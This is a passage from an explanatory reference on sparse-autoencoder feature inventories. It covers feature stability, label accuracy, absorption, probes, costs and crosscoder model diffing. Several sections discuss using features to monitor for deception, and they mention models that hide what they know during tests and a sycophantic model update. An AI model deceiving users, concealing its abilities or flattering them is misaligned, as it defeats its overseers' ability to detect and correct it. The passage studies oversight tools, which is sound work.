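Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest match in another run was a vague feature for fragments of words. The overlap also shrank as the dictionaries grew, so a developer that enlarged its dictionary to capture rarer concepts would probably get a less reproducible list.

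More training data helps, but reconstruction scores don't show when there is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*). With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's, but only 2% of the features strictly matched, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

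Part of the explanation is that several sets of features can describe the same activations equally well. Suppose an activation is (120, 0). One dictionary might have a feature with the direction (1, 0) and set it to 120. Another might have two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and set both to 100. The second coordinates cancel, so the sum is also (120, 0). Many modern dictionaries use a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in z and sets the rest to zero. If both descriptions fit within that number, TopK doesn't favor either. The older penalty on the sum of z favors the first, because its entries add up to 120 and the second's add up to 200.

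The cancelling features also look far more important than they are. Setting one of them to zero leaves a large error, (60, 80) or (60, −80), and badly damages the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan found this pattern in the direction with the enormous values. They ranked the features of GPT-2 dictionaries by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An inventory that listed the "most important" features first could therefore begin with many that are accidents of the random seed.

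One remedy, adding a penalty on the sum of z, raised the share of matched features among GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Another, removing the dominant direction before training, also worked well for the top 50 in every affected model. But across whole dictionaries, the shared fraction was still between 44% and 68%.

Other researchers are more optimistic about stability. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should make consistency a priority, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries with suitable design choices. Their score is an average correlation between matched features, so it is not comparable with a 30% share of close matches. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the most detailed comparison. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on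 one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature recurred, then repeated the exercise with other designs. Three of the results are:

| Training method | Features active per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of z | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
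| JumpReLU (each feature has its own threshold) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable method explained the least variance. About 8% of TopK features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. But the researchers also built a dictionary by pooling features from many runs and keeping those that recurred most often. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. A developer could build an inventory the same way, or at least publish how often each feature recurred.

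Gerasimov and colleagues also found that GPT-2's predictions depend mostly on stable features. Removing a sample of them damaged the predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Delisle and Tan too found that more important features tended to be more stable across all features, though the link was weak. Their results on cancelling features seem to contradict this, but those features make up only about 1% of a dictionary.

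The unstable features were often about spelling, capitalisation or punctuation, so many of the differences between two inventories may not matter to a reader concerned with safety. I would not assume the same of rare concepts, because a feature that fires once in ten million tokens can hardly affect the average loss, whatever it represents.

### No natural number of features

Changing the size of a dictionary changes both how finely it divides concepts and which concepts it covers. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. The largest also had features for earthquakes that had no equivalent in the smallest, so a reader cannot treat it as simply a more detailed edition.

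Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives the true list of features, which they call a canonical set of units. Such a set would be unique and complete, and its units would be atomic, meaning that they don't divide into simpler ones. To test completeness, they inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already held the same information, while others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked.

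"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features can be broken into smaller ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. The sparsity penalty encourages such combined features. For example, six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but describing a blue square then takes two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature and so gets a lower penalty, although it contains no new information.

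The evidence is limited because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and because the study used two small models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. That is sensible for research but makes disclosures hard to compare. If one developer reports 40 features for deception and another reports 400, the second may just have trained a larger dictionary.

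### What a list of directions leaves out

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent. The standard example is the days of the week, where a group of GPT-2 features reconstructs the activations for the day names as a circle. An inventory might list a feature for each day, or features for "early in the week" and "weekend", without showing the circle that places Monday after Sunday.

Such structure may also explain some of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in independent directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a typical feature from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries consistently found the region the 20 occupied but divided it differently each time. The unstable features of GPT-2 dictionaries also occupy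 similar regions from run to run. In such cases the region is more reliable to report than the individual features, but a list of labels has no obvious place for it.

Most inventories also cover only part of the model. Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract concepts there, so their inventory could miss concepts that are prominent only in earlier or later layers. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, but only the residual stream. Its dictionaries each contain between about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The dictionaries in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reconstruct the residual stream of Qwen3-4B well, but explain notably less of the variance in the MLP outputs of its middle layers. The paper suggests that these outputs may be too entangled to separate into a few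 directions.

The largest omission is how the model uses its features to compute an answer. An inventory might contain features for Dallas, Austin and Texas, but it would not show whether the model, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, first works out the state or has memorised the answer. To find out, researchers trace a circuit, a small set of internal parts that accounts for a particular behaviour. They check the circuit by holding everything else at its average value and testing whether the model still behaves the same way.

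*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without a feature dictionary. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. For questions about state capitals, small groups of neurons linked a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of dictionary features and had no reconstruction error.

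This result means that the best units for a searchable catalogue may not be the best ones for explaining what a model does. A developer that published only such a catalogue would do almost nothing to explain its model's behaviour. A list of neurons would still not be a good inventory, because most neurons are hard to label.

### When a concept is not in the inventory

A failed search shows only that the reader did not recognise the concept in any entry of one dictionary, for one part of the model. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the cause could be the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, the training text or the way the encoder assigns features. The concept may also be present but poorly labelled, a more specific feature may have absorbed it, or the developer may have left it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the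 field, still lists incompleteness among the field's open problems.

The London boroughs give a rough idea of how little a failed search proves. Claude 3 Sonnet knew all of them, and about 40% had no feature. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not know some fact of similar rarity, and that the dictionary would have no feature for it if the model did not. After a failed search, the probability that the model knows the fact is

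(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

That is some evidence, but far from conclusive. If only 5% of comparably rare facts have features, the probability falls only from 50% to 49%, so the search was hardly worth doing.

The absence of a common concept is more informative. If a large dictionary trained on ordinary text had no feature for lying, and retraining with several other seeds gave the same result, the absence would need an explanation. The most likely one would still be a fault in the dictionary or its labels, because any capable language model has to represent lying in some form.

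The same caution applies to features that exist but do not fire, like the concerning ones that stayed inactive while Claude Mythos Preview wrote its overly broad search query. Other features can still carry related information, as can the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

Someone with level 4 access can run text about the missing concept through the model and see whether the reconstruction error rises. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept directly in the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, even if the dictionary has no feature for it. A failed probe is better evidence of absence than a failed search, although it also covers only the layers and examples the researchers chose.

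Testing a model's behaviour is a simpler way to answer many questions about what it knows. Templeton and colleagues learned that Claude 3 Sonnet knew the boroughs by asking it to list them. Behavioural tests can also miss things, because a model may refuse to answer questions about weapons or hide what it knows. But a developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability needs to report serious attempts to elicit it, and an inventory without a matching entry adds very little to that case.

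## Do the entries mean what their labels say?

A label summarises how a feature behaves across millions of tokens, but the model that writes it usually works from only a few passages. The label can be wrong because the feature fires on unrelated text, or because it fails to fire on text that fits the label.

Suppose a feature labelled "sharks" fires on 200 passages in a sample, and 150 of those are about sharks. Its precision, the share of its activations that fit the label, is 150/200, or 75%. If the sample contains 500 passages about sharks, the feature's sensitivity, the share of those passages on which it fires, is 150/500, or 30%. Readers could not work out either number from a catalogue entry that shows the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, all of them about sharks.

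Even an accurate label describes only the text that activates the feature. Researchers need different tests to find out whether the model uses the feature for anything.

### What the strongest examples hide

Features tend to be more precise when they fire strongly, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes an earlier admission by Anthropic's researchers that unrelated meanings may be "hiding in low activations". Someone who monitors only strong activations can mostly ignore this problem, but it affects the statistics in an entry. If a feature labelled "biological weapons" fires on 0.01% of tokens, most of those tokens may have nothing to do with weapons.

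Some labels are wrong even for strong activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B that best solved each of many classification tasks. They scored features by AUC, the probability that a feature ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One feature picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a reader who searched the labels for Italy would not have found it.

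Another feature's label was right in only some languages. The feature detected mentions of living rooms with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all.

Researchers usually check labels with an automated score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They give a language model a feature's label and 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not. The model predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

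This score penalises labels that don't fit the feature's weaker activations, but it hardly measures sensitivity. Random passages almost never mention sharks, so a "sharks" feature that misses 70% of the passages about sharks can still get a perfect score. To catch the problem, the test would need passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature.

### Features that miss text they should catch

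Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to find such passages for thousands of features. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages from a sample of 2 million tokens: the ten with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

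GPT-4.1-mini was not given the feature's label, so a bad label cannot explain a low score. In early trials that included labels, the new texts activated the features less often. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general and imprecise.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, including most of the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9. But 82 of those (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. To check whether the texts were at fault, human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

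The true share of insensitive features may be higher than 6%, because the test covered only 2,061 of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled. They excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. Features for rare and dangerous subjects would probably be excluded.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in Google's dictionaries of 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. A developer that trains a larger dictionary to include rarer concepts should therefore expect somewhat less reliable entries.

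### When a narrower feature takes over

Some of these failures have a known cause. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a feature for a broad concept often fails to fire when a feature for a narrower one is active. They call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" as (0, 1). If we ignore the other properties of "sun", its activation is (1, 0), while that of "short" is (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can describe both words exactly. In each, the first feature has the direction (1, 0), and the second has a length of 1:

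| Dictionary | Direction of the second feature | z for "sun" | z for "short" | Sum of z for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have no reconstruction error, but training favours the second because it has a lower penalty and uses one feature for "short" instead of two. Its "starts with S" feature fires on "sun" but not on "short". The direction of the "short" feature still includes the information that the word begins with S.

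Chanin and colleagues found this case in one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. A feature that fired on most words beginning with S did not fire on "short", and a feature for the word itself fired instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the direction for an initial S, about a fifth as much as the main feature did, but it was about five times as active. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the S direction from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

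They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases in which the main feature does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

Spelling is a good test because the right answer is always clear. Concepts that matter for safety also come in broad and narrow versions. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for deception and another for phishing emails, and the deception feature might never fire on a phishing email. The deception feature's entry would not show this gap, because its examples include only text on which the feature fires.

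### Good scores without learned concepts

Developers could report average scores to show that an inventory is sound. Two groups have tested how informative such averages are by checking whether dictionaries that should score poorly also score well.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model labelled 100 features from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. The test could still produce bad scores, because they fell to about chance when the researchers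 fed a trained model random noise in place of each token.

One possible explanation is that the text itself is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Ds, where s is a list with a few nonzero entries for the words present, and D holds a direction for each word. A layer with random weights W turns x into

Wx = (WD)s.

The output is a sum of the same few items in new directions, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result comes from this preserved structure.

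The features themselves did differ. In the random models, most responded to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to individual tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The label score does not reflect this difference, because a feature for the word "lie" can score as well as a feature for the concept of lying. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that a dictionary has captured what the model learned. They do not claim that dictionaries of trained models are meaningless.

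Korznikov and colleagues used trained models and made part of the dictionary random instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to where it began, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Their headline comparisons between baselines and fully trained dictionaries are:

| Score | What it tests | Trained dictionary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
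| Variance explained | How closely the dictionary reproduces activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | Whether labels predict which passages activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether very few features are enough to detect a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether editing features changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because training can still put a lot of information into a direction that has to stay near its random starting point. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

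Baselines with more randomness did worse on several scores. When the researchers completely froze the directions, the dictionary explained 58% of the variance. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. The probing score is the hardest to defend, because in one comparison the completely frozen directions and the trained dictionary both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

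Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, some features were much rarer than others. Three of the four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance in this version but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

The researchers say their work criticizes how the field evaluates dictionaries and does not judge the dictionaries themselves. A developer could respond by publishing the same scores for a random baseline next to its own. The difference would be more informative than either score alone.

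### Does the model use the feature?

Researchers usually test how a feature affects a model's output by steering. In one experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The model's advice changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main findings with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. They found readable features and steered the model with them, but the steering was fragile. Its effects depended on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses. Because outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, they assume that different models learn similar features,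 and their results apply to Claude only if that assumption holds.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tests a more basic requirement, that a feature fires when its concept is present. Most of the work uses a tiny artificial model that represents 22 known concepts well. By a common standard, a dictionary has found a concept if one of its directions has a cosine of at least 0.9 with the concept's direction, ignoring the sign. A well-trained dictionary met this standard for all 22 concepts, but for two of them the matching feature did not fire on any of 500 examples of the concept, even though both cosines were above 0.999. Bal calls such matches causally inert, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already zero.

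This happened because the model had placed pairs of concepts at opposite ends of the same line, and the dictionary learned only one feature, with direction d, for each line. When the first concept is present, the activation is close to d and the encoder outputs about 1. When the second is present, the activation is close to −d and the encoder outputs about −1, which the ReLU changes to zero. The feature's value therefore never reveals the second concept, but adding a negative amount of the feature still steers the model towards it.

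Bal reports in the abstract that as many as 77% of features are inert, which exaggerates the problem. That figure comes from a deliberately poor dictionary, in which 17 of all 22 matches were inert. Bal identifies only one of those 17 as above the 0.9 standard. In a later run with stricter controls, 3 of the 18 matches above the standard were inert. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2, but only seven had a match, one of them inert, so the rate in language models is still unknown.

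Even a successful steering experiment can mislead. The simplest way to change a feature is to replace the activation h with an edited reconstruction, b + Dz′. This also removes the reconstruction error, so some of the effect may simply be damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a version that keeps the error in place:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

In an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, the edited direction had two parts, one that tracked the concept but did not affect the output and one that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. The experiment therefore showed that the direction could control the answer, but not how the model normally reaches it.

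### Simple probes usually work better

If a dictionary's features match the concepts a model uses, they should help researchers detect those concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing classifiers built on dictionary features with ordinary probes on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also compared them under harder conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, errors in the training labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts.

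Feature-based classifiers might do best on some tasks by luck, so the researchers imagined someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever scores best on a validation set. They measured whether adding feature-based classifiers to the choices improved the final result. Under normal conditions, these classifiers scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on new data. Adding them did not help under the harder conditions either.

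When classifiers built on features could use every token of a text and ordinary probes could use only the last, the feature classifiers won on 19.6% of the tasks in a smaller set. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Other comparisons had similar results. Korznikov and colleagues cite negative results on practical tasks from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also from 2025. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers steered a model towards a chosen output language. A direction taken directly from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for dictionary features, although the two methods used different layers. A developer that wants to monitor for a known risk should therefore start with a probe and publish the probe's error rates.

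Probes are limited too, because someone has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the autoencoders are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this point, citing work by Peng and colleagues, and Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments offer some support. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but it didn't always match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. When the researchers read the sentences where the two differed, they found that many were ungrammatical and had been mislabeled in the dataset. Another feature led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a different dataset were more likely to end with a full stop than the human ones.

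The researchers found both problems through the features, and later confirmed that ordinary probes could also have revealed them. The single feature was also considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe on the sentences that were mislabelled in the grammar dataset.

Labels used for discovery don't need to be as accurate, because a wrong one wastes only the time it takes to check it. But someone has to be able to check, as Anthropic's researchers could with the transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. Readers of a level 2 inventory would get the same kind of leads but couldn't follow them up.

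### An entry labelled "deception"

An inventory might include a feature labelled "deception" whose strongest examples come from a spy novel and a news report about fraud. These examples show only that the feature fires when the model reads about deception. It might also fire when the model warns a user about a scam or lies to one. Templeton and colleagues describe similar features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which respond both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws.

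A feature that fires on both reading and doing will mostly pick up reading, because people ask about lies far more often than a model tells serious ones. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in 1,000, and that the feature fires in 90% of those conversations and in 5% of all others. The probability that the model is deceiving the user in a conversation where the feature fires is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%.

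The label may be entirely accurate and the feature very sensitive, and still about 98% of its alarms would be false.

Lamsiyah and colleagues sort the evidence for claims about features into weak, moderate and stronger. They distinguish four kinds of claim, each of which needs its own tests. Applied to the imagined entry, their scheme looks roughly like this:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
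|---|---|---|---|
| The feature represents deception | The label fits a selection of strong examples | The label predicts whether the feature fires on new texts with and without deception | The label also holds for difficult cases, such as honest mistakes, and separates the feature from similar ones, such as secrecy |
| It can detect deception by the model | It fires in the transcripts that researchers used to choose it | It detects deception in new transcripts, and researchers compare it with an ordinary probe | It also works on new kinds of task, with known error rates, and does not rely on giveaway words |
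| The model uses it to deceive | It is active while the model deceives | Suppressing it reduces deception | The effect remains after controls for reconstruction error, and researchers have tested other routes by which it could arise |
| Steering with it makes the model more honest | A few chosen conversations improve | The model deceives less across many tests, and researchers check its other abilities | It does better than simpler methods, the effect lasts, and researchers have measured the side effects |

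An ordinary level 2 entry gives only weak evidence for the first claim. A developer could raise this to moderate by testing the label on new texts, including texts that should activate the feature according to the label but don't.

The other three claims are about the model's own conduct, so testing them requires transcripts in which it deceived someone. Researchers can identify those only with evidence that the model said something false or misleading and had information showing otherwise. Such transcripts would be much better evidence of deception than the feature's entry. If the feature then proved reliable on new transcripts, it could help researchers find similar cases that the behavioural tests had missed.

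## What would an inventory cost to make and keep current?

A developer could probably make a labelled inventory of one layer of a frontier model for less than a million dollars, a small sum for a company that trains such models. Paying people to check every entry would cost many times more, and the company would have to repeat much of the work whenever it changed the model.

### Collecting activations

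The developer first has to run the model on billions of tokens and record its activations. For the original Gemma Scope in 2024, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of them. In Gemma 2 9B, an activation from the residual stream is a list of 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, so 8 billion tokens fill about 115 terabytes at one point in one layer. The total was large because the team covered every layer of two models. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again, and it reused the stored activations to train dictionaries with different settings.

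Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the same step for a much larger model. In February 2026, the company collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers modified an inference server, the software that answers users' requests, so that it also saved activations. Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups processed 3 billion tokens in six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $1,400.

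A large dictionary needs more text than that. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens to train its dictionary of 16 million GPT-4 features, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. At Goodfire's speed, the same ten groups would process that much text in about 80 hours, at a cost of around $19,000, and produce 440 terabytes of data.

### Training the dictionary

Training a single small dictionary takes little computing power. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a training time of about 24 hours on one GPU. Based on Google DeepMind's figures, training a dictionary of 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens also takes about a day, on eight of Google's own chips. But the team trained more than 2,000 dictionaries, counting each level of sparsity separately, and the project took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020.

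Google's second release is bigger. A dictionary with F features for activations of d numbers has about 2dF parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. For Gemma 3 27B, d is 5,376 and the larger dictionaries have 262,144 features, so each has 2.8 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the model itself. The basic grid for that model has 744 dictionaries, including smaller ones, with roughly a trillion parameters in total. Dictionaries that span several layers are larger still. McDougall and colleagues explain that the parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, because features in one layer also need directions in the others.

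For a frontier model, suppose the developer wants 34 million features, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and that activations have 7,168 numbers, as in Kimi K2. The dictionary would have about 490 billion parameters. Training takes around six operations per parameter per token, so 40 billion tokens would require

6 × 490 billion × 40 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the computation takes about 81,000 GPU-hours and costs about $240,000. Software that skips inactive features could lower that cost considerably.

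### Labelling

Labelling starts with finding each feature's activating examples. For *FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, this step took an estimated 4,920 GPU-hours across all the experiments. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the cost of having a language model write the labels as

cost per feature = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out,

where P_in and P_out are the prices of input and output tokens, T_prompt is the length of the instructions, T_feature is the length of the examples and T_out is the length of the label.

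This reference's own estimate assumes that each of 34 million features needs 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The input would cost 34 million × 2,000 × $8 / 1 million = $544,000, and the output 34 million × 50 × $40 / 1 million = $68,000. The total is $612,000 for one layer, or 1.8 cents per feature. At Fable 5.1's prices of $10 and $50, the total would have been $765,000.

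Published estimates are much lower. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI priced its labelling method with a cheap model and an expensive one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and showed it 40 short passages per feature.

| Labelling model | Estimate by | Cost per million features | Cost for 34 million |
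|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | This reference | $18,000 | $612,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EleutherAI | $3,400 | $116,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Paulo and colleagues | $200 | $6,800 |
| GPT-4o mini | EleutherAI | $160 | $5,400 |

The difference comes partly from the price of the model and partly from EleutherAI's shorter prompts, which use about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens. Fable 5.2 would cost about $300,000 with prompts of that length. EleutherAI found that better models write better labels, but open models do reasonably well. Scoring the labels costs extra, and EleutherAI's version of the usual score cost slightly less than writing the labels. An older method, in which the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, would have cost $96,000 per million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

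A developer could also label only some of the features. Leaving out the roughly 65% that never fired in Anthropic's test of its largest dictionary would cut the cost from $612,000 to about $214,000, but it might also leave out rare concepts. Alternatively, a cheap model could label everything and Fable 5.2 could relabel the 5% that look most relevant to safety, for about $36,000 in total. This works only if the cheap model's labels are good enough to identify the right 5%, and it could miss a badly mislabelled feature, like the one for Italian items.

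### Could people check millions of entries?

At one minute per entry, reviewing 34 million entries would take about 567,000 hours, or around 280 people working full time for a year. At $50 an hour, the review would cost about $28 million for one layer. A minute is optimistic, because a reviewer must look beyond the strongest examples to catch misleading labels. Paulo and colleagues call manual interpretation infeasible at this scale. When EleutherAI compared machine labels with human ones, the models labelled 350 features and the human labelled 35.

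People could still check a random sample. A thousand entries would take about 17 hours, and if 10% of the labels in the sample were wrong, the true rate would probably be within two percentage points of that. Readers would then know how far to trust the labels in general. But the check could easily miss a badly mislabelled feature for something dangerous, since any particular entry has a 1 in 34,000 chance of being included. Reviewers would do better to spend most of their time on entries that automated tests flag, although they would then depend on those tests.

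Without full human review, collecting, training and labelling would cost roughly $870,000 for one layer, and perhaps $50 million for a model with 60 layers. A frontier developer could afford either. A university could pay for cheap labels but would struggle to train a dictionary of this size, and for a closed model it would also need access to the activations.

Researchers' time may be scarcer than money at the AI companies. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders, though it hopes the release will be useful to others.

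### Keeping up with new versions

Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about five months. The first came out in June, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed in November. An inventory that took a few months to make and check could describe a model that most customers had stopped using. Reusing the old feature dictionary for a new version would be risky, since the effects of individual features often changed even during the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview.

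A developer could update the existing dictionary, as Google did for the chat versions of Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues report that this shortened training and made the two sets of dictionaries directly comparable. A developer could therefore keep many labels and recheck the features whose examples had changed. This approach suits an update that starts from the previous version's weights. A model trained from scratch arranges its concepts in different directions, so its developer would need a new dictionary.

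### Listing only what changed

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find what differs. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken it to programmers reviewing the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest that it could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. Anthropic used it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training.

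The main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models and describes them with a single list z:

ĥ_old = b_old + D_old z

ĥ_new = b_new + D_new z

Each feature has one number in z but two directions, one for each model. If its direction in the old model has zero length, the feature contributes nothing there and appears to be new. If its two directions have similar lengths, the models share the feature.

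*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this test can be wrong in two ways. Both come from the original sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's number by the sum of its two lengths. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.3 in the old model and 1 in the new one, and its number in z is 1. If a is the length of the old direction, that direction adds (0.3 − a)² + λa to the loss. With λ = 0.6, the loss is lowest when a is zero and the new direction has a length of 0.7, so the concept looks new even though the old model had it too.

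The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. If both directions have a length of 1, the penalty is 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature (1 + 1) or two separate ones, so the penalty does not favor the single shared feature, which is the accurate description.

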